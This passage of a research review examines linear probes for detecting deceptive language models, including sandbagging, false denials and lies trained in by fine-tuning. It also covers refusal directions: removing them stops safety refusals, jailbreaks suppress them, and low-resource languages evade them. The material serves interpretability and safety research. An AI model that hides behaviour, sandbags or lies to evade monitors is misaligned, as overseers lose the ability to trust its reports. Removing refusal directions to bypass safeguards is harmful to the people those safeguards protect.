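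This is a striking improvement, but a search guided by target labels can succeed even when two kinds of lie have nothing in common. Suppose lies differ from honest replies by $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ in role-play and by $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ in sandbagging. On sandbagging, the role-play probe has a gap of 0 between lies and honest replies, but keeping only the first and third components raises the gap to 2. Among 100 components with random signs, about half would have matching signs in both settings by chance, and the search would find them.

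Another result fits this explanation. Yoo and Skapars kept the components that mattered most to a probe trained on sandbagging, but gave them the weights from a probe trained on role-play. The AUROC on sandbagging fell below 0.5, so some of these components apparently point in opposite directions for the two kinds of lie.

Choosing the components without target data gives better evidence for a shared part. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest, described the difference and rated how well it would generalise. Keeping only the 19 top-rated components raised the probe's AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider trading, closing 78% of the gap to the label-guided search, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. So the role-play probe contained a general part that another model could recognise from examples,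 but this method missed most of the gain that the label-guided search found on sandbagging.

Yoo and Skapars disagree with Natarajan and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Both studies used labels from each target, one to select components and the other to select instructions. Only five components were useful for more than one target, and two of the three targets involve insider trading.

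Al Zami and colleagues ran the held-out-domain test that Ying and colleagues did not run for truth. They used the first five datasets in the Liars' Bench table plus a set of instruction pairs. Probes trained on one set had a mean AUROC of 0.983 on that set and 0.732 on the others. When they trained on five sets and tested on the sixth, the mean on the unseen set rose to 0.850, or 0.915 without the knowledge-report set. This is the best evidence so far that different kinds of lie have something in common. A baseline that used only the wording would show how much of what they share is in the text.

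A shared representation of deception may also have more to do with character than with lying. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) had models play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The study averaged the activations for each role and trained probes using only the main directions along which the roles differed. On two small Llama models, these probes transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than probes trained on the full activations.

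Al Zami and colleagues extended the method to larger models, using a single direction computed by subtracting the average honest role from the average deceptive one. It transferred better than single-dataset probes on Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but not on Qwen. On Llama, its mean AUROC outside the knowledge report was 0.917. A direction built without any deceptive roles, by contrasting flatterers and yes-men with critics and sceptics, reached 0.936. When false and true denials used identical words, none of the main role-based directions on Llama beat the best random ones. The shared signal may therefore partly reflect a smooth or evasive manner that often accompanies lies.

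A false "I do not know" has no such manner to reveal the lie. To detect these lies, the researchers built a direction from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, each followed by the same denial. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on Llama (0.793) and Mistral (0.840), narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma. If it tracks what the model knows, as they suspect, catching false denials may require comparing what the model knows with what it claims.

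### From instructed to spontaneous lies

Probes trained on instructed lies may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* tested this on Llama-3.1-70B with scenarios that either ordered the model to deceive or only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous ones with an AUROC of 0.918 using the best combination of tokens, while a probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.981 on new spontaneous lies.

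An invented example shows how such an asymmetry can arise. Let the first entry of the activations track deception and the second track obedience to a strange instruction, and let both vary with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Instructed lies differ from honest replies by $(1, 3)$ and spontaneous lies by $(1, 0)$. The gap between average scores is 1 in both directions. But the spontaneous probe ignores the second entry, while the instructed probe gives it most of the weight, so irrelevant variation swamps the gap:

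| Difference-of-means probe | Tested on | Gap | Spread of scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous $(1, 0)$ | Instructed lies | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Instructed $(1, 3)$ | Spontaneous lies | 1 | 3.2 | 0.59 |

The real probes did much better, so they must share more than this. They shared less when they had to name the type of lie. Probes trained on spontaneous lies correctly labelled all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Guessing among the three labels would get a third right.

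The advantage mostly reversed for steering. Adding the direction for instructed fabrication raised a judge's fabrication rating on spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the direction for spontaneous fabrication raised it to 46. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions, though few scenarios produced fabrications. The model therefore seems to use something common to both settings, even though a probe for instructed lies also picks up much that is specific to instructions.

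The timing of the signal also differed. Instructed lies can be detected before the model writes anything, but at the last token of the prompt, a probe for spontaneous lies had an AUROC of only 0.604. A monitor that reads only the prompt would miss most spontaneous lies.

Lies that a model learns in training are even less like instructed lies. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to hide a behaviour, such as deliberately failing mathematics questions, and to deny it when asked. To exclude honest mistakes, they kept only responses whose written reasoning gave a clear sign that the model knew about the behaviour. They then trained a separate instruction-pair probe for each model. The probes' median AUROC was 0.91 on prompted lies and 0.75 on trained ones, and their balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

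The type of lie seems to contribute at least as much as fine-tuning to the standard probe's poor performance. When Cooney and colleagues instructed the original Qwen 3.5 27B to conceal the user's gender, without fine-tuning it, the standard probe's AUROC was only 0.68. A different probe, which reads the model's answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?", scored at least 0.90 on the instructed model and deteriorated only after fine-tuning.

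### Which changes the probes survive

Deception probes transfer more easily across subjects than across other kinds of change, but a perfect score can still mislead. *Rift* reports perfect transfer between subjects, but every lie followed a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A text classifier that looked for the word "fiction" would also score 1.0 for every pair of subjects. The floor and ceiling on Garg's scale are therefore the same, and a probe on the activations has no room to improve on the text classifier. The probe scored at least 0.965 at every layer, as we might expect if it relied on a cue visible from the first few words.

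The same doubt applies to *Rift*'s perfect transfer from English to Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. If the prompts kept the same game in each language, the probe may have detected the game rather than deception. In one experiment, a probe transferred between model families with a mean AUROC of 0.933, but its AUROC dropped to 0.821 when the template used to elicit lies also changed.

Deception probes should therefore transfer across subjects, especially when each fact appears in both an honest and a deceptive setting. They can also transfer from instructed to spontaneous lies in similar scenarios, at least for ranking replies. They are least reliable when the kind of lie changes, and it is still unknown whether they transfer across languages. Some of these gaps may be smaller in larger or better models. Cooney and colleagues found that probes detected prompted lies better in more capable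 models, but their comparison did not cover lies learned in training.

The evidence suggests that language models have overlapping representations for some kinds of lies, but not all. Lies that involve playing a part or telling a cover story seem to overlap considerably, and a probe trained on several of these kinds can often detect another kind. False claims of ignorance and deliberately wrong test answers overlap much less with them, perhaps because the model can produce both in the same tone as an honest reply.

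## Refusal: a shared core with specific parts

Refusal is easier to study than deception because a reply usually makes it obvious whether the model declined. Researchers have tested refusal directions mainly by steering, whereas they have tested truth and deception directions mainly as classifiers, so we know more about how refusal directions affect a model's behaviour than about how well they would work as probes.

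### One direction for harmful requests

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a difference-of-means direction that seemed to govern refusal. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests too. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to describe the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

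The direction carried over to 100 harmful requests that the researchers had not used to find it. But the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. The experiments also covered only English requests that a model declined on safety grounds, and models decline for other reasons, such as lacking the necessary information.

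### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, in order to separate harm from refusal. They looked at activations on the last token of the user's request and on the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers that mark the start of a chat model's reply.

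| Request | What its activation resembles at the end of the request | What it resembles at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Other harmful requests | Harmless requests that the model answers |
| Harmless but refused | Other harmless requests | Harmful requests that the model refuses |

The activations thus reflect harmfulness at the last token of the request and the coming refusal a few tokens later. The difference of means at the first of these positions gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the second gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. This low similarity alone is weak evidence that the model represents two separate concepts, because activations on a word and on a formatting marker can differ for many reasons.

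Steering gives better evidence. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When the models received the request without the question, adding either direction made them refuse, so counting refusals alone would not have shown the difference.

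A reader of the online summary, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal in context. Their results for harmful requests fit this reply, since adding the refusal direction turned "Certainly" into "No". A direction that made the request seem more harmful would have pushed the model towards "Certainly". But if the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" regardless of its assessment of harm, the experiment can't show that the direction leaves that assessment unchanged.

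The distinction has held up in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of such judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. *HARC* (2026) also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful, whereas *HARC* found that jailbreaks suppress both signals. Jailbreaks may well vary in which signals they suppress.

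Harmfulness seems to be more domain-specific than refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* tracked Olmo 3 7B through training and found that the directions for different kinds of harm never converged on a single direction, although they shared a structured space. The content that leads to refusal also differs between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models and found that refusals depended on harm in two and on broader moral content in one, with unclear results for the fourth.

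### Across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Russian. Removing a refusal direction found in English greatly reduced refusals in the other languages. Directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, and the directions from different languages were nearly parallel. Because the requests were the same in every language, differences in topic could not affect the comparison.

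Yoruba was an exception. Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any steering, compared with 2% in English. The researchers therefore limited their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests.

Yoruba was also the only language in the set for which researchers clearly have few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B. The model initially answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. When a model already answers 92% of harmful requests, removing a direction can't raise the figure much, so Ivanova measured the share of the remaining refusals that disappeared:

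$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A value of 1 means that no refusals remained, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means that refusals increased. Applied to Ivanova's figures, the formula gives:

| Direction found in | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
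| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction accounts for most of the model's few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, but the directions found in those two languages don't work even in the language they came from. The −1.30 makes a rise in refusals from 12% to 28% look larger than it is. Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This seems slightly too strong for Tajik, whose direction eliminated 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English.

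The asymmetry makes sense if the model has one refusal direction that is hard to find from Bashkir or Tajik examples. Suppose a refusal adds $(1, 0)$ to the activations and harmful requests also differ from harmless ones by $(0, 0.5)$ for unrelated reasons, such as their vocabulary. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the difference of means is $(0.95, 0.5)$, which has a cosine of 0.88 with the refusal direction. If the model refuses 12%, the difference is $(0.12, 0.5)$ and the cosine is only 0.23. The method that Ivanova adopted from Wang and colleagues reduces this problem by discarding harmful requests that the model isn't inclined to refuse. But this probably leaves few examples in Bashkir and Tajik, which would make the estimated direction noisy.

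Ivanova also measured how well harmful and harmless requests separate in the activations, using the silhouette score. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to examples of its own class and $b$ its average distance to the other class. The score is the average of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score approaches 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 for clusters that overlap completely. It was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. This is roughly the same order as the refusal rates, which suggests that the model often fails to refuse in the lower-scoring languages because it barely distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in them.

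However, the silhouette score depends on every dimension of the activations, and a probe needs only one direction. If activations had 100 dimensions that varied equally, and the two classes differed by three standard deviations along one of them, the silhouette score would be about 0.02, but a probe along that dimension would have an AUROC of 0.98. Ivanova also computed the scores at a layer that suits English, but the difference between harmful and harmless requests aligned best with the English direction in later layers for Bashkir and in earlier layers for Tajik.

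*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) supports this more optimistic reading. It found that a harmfulness direction taken from languages with plenty of training text still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in languages with little, even when the model did not refuse. Strengthening the direction could restore refusals, although according to the paper some cases may need new training because the model separates the two kinds of request too weakly. In Ivanova's experiment, adding the English direction reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So in these languages the model seems to have a usable refusal mechanism that harmful requests often fail to trigger.

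How far refusal generalizes across languages probably depends on the model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that refusal is independent of language only in models whose safety features overlap little with their features for identifying a language. Ivanova tested only one model and relied on machine translations, which were hardest to check in Bashkir. A mistranslated request may no longer be harmful, in which case the model would be right to answer it.

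### Across reasons for refusing

A chat model may also decline because it can't do what the user asks, because the question makes no sense, or because the user has mistaken it for a person. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six categories concern safety, content policy or professional advice, two concern the model's limits, and two concern incomplete or unanswerable questions. The last category consists of harmless requests that sound harmful.

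Joad and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each category of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal. The categories formed two groups, one for safety and policy and the other for the model's limits and unclear questions. They conclude that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions.

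These cosines are hard to interpret because ten of the 11 directions use harmless examples from the same pool. Suppose the average activations for harassment requests, incomplete questions and harmless prompts are equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the lines from the harmless prompts to the other two meet at 60 degrees, and the cosine between the directions is 0.5. The two kinds of refusal would then have no more in common with each other than either has with harmless prompts. So a cosine near 0.5 is not evidence for a shared refusal direction, though it doesn't rule one out.

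Joad and colleagues took prompts that a model had refused, drawn from all 11 categories, then removed a direction and counted how many of the prompts the model answered. Removing a single-category direction reversed between 0% and 14% of the refusals on Gemma and between 14% and 39% on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen-7B, eight of the 11 single-category directions reversed less than 13%, but the other three reversed 48%, 60% and 74%. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81% on Gemma, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen.

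The mixed direction resembles a joint probe, whose success can be misleading because it may only add up separate directions. But that explanation works less well for removal. If the 11 directions were at right angles to one another, removing their average would take away only one eleventh of each. If each category instead combined a shared part with an equally large part of its own, the cosine between any two would be 0.5 and the results would look more like those of Joad and colleagues:

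| What the categories share | After removing another category's direction | After removing the average direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The category's own part is intact | 91% of its own part remains |
| A part as large as each category's own | Half of the shared part remains | None of the shared part remains |

The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the models use a shared part when they refuse. But it tested the same categories that went into the mixture, so only a test on a held-out domain could show whether the mixed direction extends to a new reason for refusing.

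Some of the low figures for single categories are also puzzling. Removing the direction for general safety refusals reversed only 2% of refusals on Gemma, yet the paper also reports that removing a safety-derived direction eliminates most safety refusals and leaves many other kinds in place. Arditi and colleagues likewise found that removing one such direction was enough to stop models from refusing harmful requests. The mixture of test prompts may explain part of the difference.

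#### What steering towards refusal proves

Joad and colleagues put more weight on the opposite experiment, in which they added each direction to the activations. All 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse, but also 93% to 100% of the prompts it should answer. Its accuracy was about 50%, which is what a model would get on this balanced test by refusing everything. The researchers describe the directions as a single control that turns refusal up or down.

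This is weaker evidence for a shared representation than it appears. Suppose a model refuses whenever $r^{\top}x$ exceeds some threshold, where $x$ is the activation and $r$ is the direction that triggers refusal. Adding a direction $d$ raises this quantity by $r^{\top}d$, so any direction that overlaps with $r$ will cause refusals if the push is large enough. The researchers chose the size of the push aiming for the model to refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, which would make the refusal rates similar even if the overlaps differed. Once a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions no longer show up in its refusal rate.

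The experiment shows that each direction overlaps with something that triggers refusal. In a related experiment, random combinations of features had much weaker effects, so not every disturbance makes a model refuse. But the researchers built the directions from prompts that the model refuses, so some overlap was likely. The equal rise in refusals of harmless requests shows that none of the directions helps the model distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

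The wording of the refusals varied with the direction used. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and several of the safety directions produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. The shared part of the directions therefore affects whether the model refuses, while the specific part of each direction affects how it refuses.

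#### Common and specific features

Joad and colleagues found a similar division with sparse autoencoders. For each category, they looked for features that were active more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. A small group of these features appeared in all the categories, but more of them appeared in only one or a few. These more specific features included ones for legal disclaimers and for replies such as "I don't understand".

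A language model labelled the features, and its labels for the common ones were inconsistent. They linked several of these features to harm when the examples came from a safety dataset, and to the model's limits when the examples came from a dataset of unsupported requests. This would make sense if the features represent the act of declining and the labels reflect the examples' topics. The researchers also looked only at the token just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal dominates. They might have found fewer common features and more specific ones at the request's last token.

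*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that activations differ with the reason for refusing. It compared "I don't know" refusals with safety refusals in six models, using 213 sets of matched prompts. At every layer, activations for the two kinds of refusal were less similar to each other than those for the matching control prompts. So at the last token of the prompt, the activations already contain information about why the model is about to decline.

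### Correct and mistaken refusals

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that models represent over-refusal differently from correct refusal, which would make over-refusal easier to fix. They gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests and harmless tasks with alarming content, such as classifying the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" The direction for refusing harmful requests was much the same across tasks, while the direction for over-refusal depended on the task. The cosine similarity between the average over-refusal direction and the general refusal direction was 0.41.

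The evidence for task dependence is limited. All 48 over-refusals in the original dataset came from two tasks, sentiment analysis and translation. Maskey and colleagues later extended the dataset to 12 tasks and 233 over-refusals, but 155 of these came from a single task, identifying keywords. A direction estimated from a few examples is noisy, particularly when the refused and answered prompts differ only slightly, as they did here. Some of the variation between tasks may therefore be noise.

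The researchers also repeated the analysis on two other models. They calculated how much of the variation among task-specific directions a single direction could capture:

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

A single direction describes refusals of harmful requests well in all three models. Llama is the only model where it describes over-refusals clearly less well. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were nearly the same in Gemma, with a cosine of 0.90, and even in Llama the cosine was 0.67 on the extended dataset. Maskey and colleagues therefore treat the over-refusal result as established only for Llama.

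Probes separated over-refusals from correct refusals perfectly from the first layer onwards. But the two sets of prompts came from different sources, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have relied on differences in wording between them.

Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harm and refusal offers another explanation for the moderate cosines. A harmful request that the model refuses may differ from an ordinary request by a harmfulness part $h$ and a refusal part $r$, while a harmless request that it refuses differs only by $r$. If $h$ and $r$ are at right angles, the cosine between $h+r$ and $r$ is

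$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^{2}+\lVert h\rVert^{2}}}$$

This is 0.71 if the parts are equally long and 0.41 if $h$ is about 2.2 times as long as $r$. So the model could use exactly the same refusal direction in both cases. However, Maskey and colleagues also used the last token of the prompt, where the harmfulness part should be relatively weak, so this may explain only some of the difference.

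Steering also suggests that the two kinds of refusal have much in common, because neither of the two methods tested reduced over-refusals without also removing many correct refusals. Removing the general direction from Llama reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. A more selective method, tailored to each task, eliminated all of the over-refusals but still reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 30%.

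### Cones of refusal directions

All these studies find directions by averaging activations, which yields one direction per set of examples. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched instead for any direction that controls refusal. Adding the direction had to increase refusals steadily, and removing it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. Many directions met these requirements, forming what the researchers call a concept cone.

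A cone consists of all combinations of a few basis directions with weights that are not negative:

$$\lambda_1 b_1+\lambda_2 b_2+\dots+\lambda_n b_n,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

With $b_1=(1,0)$ and $b_2=(0,1)$, the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains $(1,1)$ and $(3,1)$ but not $(1,-1)$, which a subspace would also contain. The cone excludes negative weights because they could turn a push towards refusal into a push away from it. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with more dimensions in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

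Directions at right angles to each other could still belong to one mechanism. The researchers found that removing one direction in an early layer can weaken another in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

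They found several directions that came close to meeting this criterion. Each still affected refusal, although the ones found later had weaker effects. On Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the usual difference-of-means direction. We would not expect the effects to add up this way if the directions all captured the same mechanism.

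These results rule out the strong claim that refusal depends on only one direction. They don't show that each direction serves a different topic, language or reason for refusing, because the researchers did not assign the directions to domains. The researchers also note that optimising every direction to produce the same target replies may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They had generated the target replies to harmful requests by removing the difference-of-means direction, so their search favoured directions with similar effects. Searching separately for directions that control "I don't know" replies and directions that control safety refusals, and comparing them, would connect the cones to the categories of Joad and colleagues.

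### What refusals have in common

The most general part of refusal appears to be the step that turns a decision into a reply, perhaps because all refusals end in similar output. The reasons for refusing are represented more specifically. A direction found in one language often controls refusals in others, including languages in which the model rarely refuses. This is stronger evidence of generality than any joint probe provides for truth, because the researchers found the direction without using the test languages. The evidence that one direction covers different reasons for refusing is weaker, because the mixed direction that worked was found using examples from every category.

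A probe for this shared part should be able to detect when a model is about to refuse, even in an unfamiliar language. It would not show whether the refusal is justified, and it would miss a harmful request that the model is about to answer.

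## Uncertainty: whether the model's own answer is right

A model that answers a question instead of refusing may still be wrong, and its wrong answers often sound as confident as its right ones. Correctness probes use a model's activations to predict which of its answers are wrong. They transfer well between sets of factual questions but poorly from factual questions to mathematical word problems. They may also detect how hard a question is more than anything the model represents about its own answer.

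### Where the labels come from

To label data for a correctness probe, researchers mark the model's own answers against a key, with $y_j=+1$ if the answer to question $j$ is right and $y_j=-1$ if it is wrong. The probe can read the activations at the end of the question, before the model answers, or at the end of the answer. A probe at the end of the question predicts whether the model is likely to answer correctly, so a system could use it to send hard questions to a stronger model. A probe at the end of the answer can also use information about the answer's wording.

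Both kinds differ from a truth probe in a way that affects transfer. Truth datasets usually contain matched true and false sentences, so most of their subject matter cancels out. But a model usually answers each question only once, so its right and wrong answers belong to different questions. Suppose the activation on question $j$ is a part $f_j$ that depends on the question's content plus a part $y_j c$ that tracks whether the model will be right. The difference of means is then

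$$\theta = 2c + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{right}} f_j - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{wrong}} f_j$$

The last two terms contain whatever distinguishes the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. In trivia this might be how famous the people in the question are, and in word problems it might be the number of steps. Either feature could predict success in its own task but not in the other.

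The labels also require wrong answers, which capable models rarely give to easy questions. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, got around this by impairing a model, either by adding random noise to its attention layers or by training it to do worse on easy science questions. They then trained a probe on the impaired model and applied it to the original one. On hard questions, this probe's confidence matched the original model's accuracy better than the confidence of a probe trained without the impairment. Artificial uncertainty therefore seems to resemble real uncertainty at least partly, though the experiments covered only multiple-choice questions in science and related fields.

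### Seven tasks and little transfer

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained correctness probes on a wide variety of question-answering datasets. A probe trained on one dataset generally failed on the others, except when the tasks called for similar skills, such as recalling facts. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues write in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) that Orgad and colleagues concluded a model encodes several notions of truthfulness instead of a universal one.

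Azizian and colleagues asked whether such failures come from how researchers train probes or from the models themselves. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA test general knowledge, SQuAD asks about a supplied passage, and BioASQ covers biology. SVAMP and GSM8K contain math word problems, which are harder in GSM8K. The main probe was a logistic regression on Qwen's last layer, at the token that ends the answer. They found similar results with another layer, another token and the other two models.

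Probes for the three general-knowledge datasets worked on one another, while biology and mathematics stood apart. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, found a similar pattern with other datasets and a different kind of classifier, a random forest. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Exam questions | 0.72 | 0.76 |
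| Reading comprehension (RACE) | Exam questions | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Commonsense (SWAG) | Exam questions | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Commonsense | Commonsense | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Exam questions | Commonsense | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Exam questions and reading comprehension | Commonsense | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The commonsense task looks separate from the other tasks here, but much less so on Mistral than on Llama 2.

### The case for orthogonal directions

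Azizian and colleagues make a stronger claim than failed transfer in the title of their paper, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, and support it with several further measurements.

Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a cosine above 0.7. Pairs with higher cosines also transferred better, but the cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost. The paper attributes the failures to low similarity, but a correlation can't establish that cause. A cosine below 0.5 can also be far higher than chance would produce.

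Directions with low cosine similarity can also transfer well, as Ying and colleagues' truth probes did. Armstrong and colleagues computed directions that distinguish correct from incorrect candidate answers on ARC's science questions, a biology part of MMLU, and TruthfulQA. In two small models, all the cosines between these directions were smaller than 0.15 in magnitude. Still, the ARC direction identified the right answer in related MMLU subjects 6 to 20 percentage points more often than the model's own probabilities did, but it failed on TruthfulQA.

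Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only a few entries of the activation vector. They replaced the usual penalty on large weights with

$$\lambda\sum_k |\theta_k|$$

which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The sparse probes did as well as the ordinary ones, and most pairs had less than 15% of their entries in common. TriviaQA and Natural Questions overlapped by more than 30%.

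However, disjoint entries are weak evidence of separate representations. Suppose two entries both track correctness in every task. A sparse probe needs only one of them, so small differences in the data might lead to a trivia probe that uses the first and a biology probe that uses the second. The two probes would share no entries and have a cosine of 0, but each would work on the other's task.

In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, and right and wrong answers differed much less than the tasks did. The researchers suggest that this clustering explains the failed transfer. But shifting all of a task's activations by the same vector adds the same amount to every score in that task, which can stop a threshold from separating right answers from wrong ones but leaves the AUROC unchanged. On Mistral, Ha and Vo's exam probe ranked answers to the reading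 questions nearly as well as the reading probe did, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.79, but its accuracy was only 59%, against 72%.

### Training on the other six

The held-out-domain test is more informative than the cosines. When Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, its performance dropped substantially whichever task they left out. A classifier with 16 small neural networks and a component that chose among them did no better than the linear probe, even when the researchers tuned its settings on the test task.

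They then used labels from the seventh task, this time to find the best weighted sum of the six other probes. The result was still worse than a probe trained on the seventh task alone. Each task's best direction therefore contains something the other six lack, though it may also partly overlap with them.

One probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes. The researchers argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. Directions that partly oppose each other would interfere, but seven identical directions would add up to a longer copy of the same direction, which would still work. For difference-of-means probes, the two methods give the same direction if every task has the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong ones. The comparison therefore can't show whether the tasks share a direction or have separate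 ones.

One of their other experiments suggests that the probes do share something. They tried to set a threshold that would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task, using the probes trained on the other six:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from labelled examples | 25% | 56% |
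| A version designed for several tasks | 9% | 24% |

The researchers' main lesson was that a cautious method rejects many right answers, since the only one that reliably stayed under the limit rejected three quarters of them. But a probe that had learned nothing useful would accept right and wrong answers equally often. If the scores were normally distributed and every task were alike, the three rows would correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.63 to 0.72, which is better than chance but well below the AUROC of a probe trained on the task itself.

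### How orthogonal and general directions can coexist

These results seem to conflict with the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues proposed, but a model could produce both. Suppose that in each of three tasks, right answers differ from wrong ones by 1 along a shared direction and by 2 along a direction specific to the task. All these directions are at right angles, and activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 along each. The cosine between any two tasks' probes is then only 0.2. The table compares this invented model with one in which the tasks have nothing in common but each task's own probe works equally well:

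| Difference-of-means probe | AUROC with a shared part | AUROC with nothing shared |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test task | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Trained on all three tasks | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Trained on one other task | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Trained on the two other tasks | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| The shared direction alone | 0.76 | None exists |

The model with a shared part reproduces most of what Azizian and colleagues found. Its probes have low cosines and transfer poorly, and training on the other tasks helps only a little, but one direction still works on every task. The two models differ mainly in whether transfer falls to chance or stays somewhat above it, and the results on unseen tasks suggest that it stays above.

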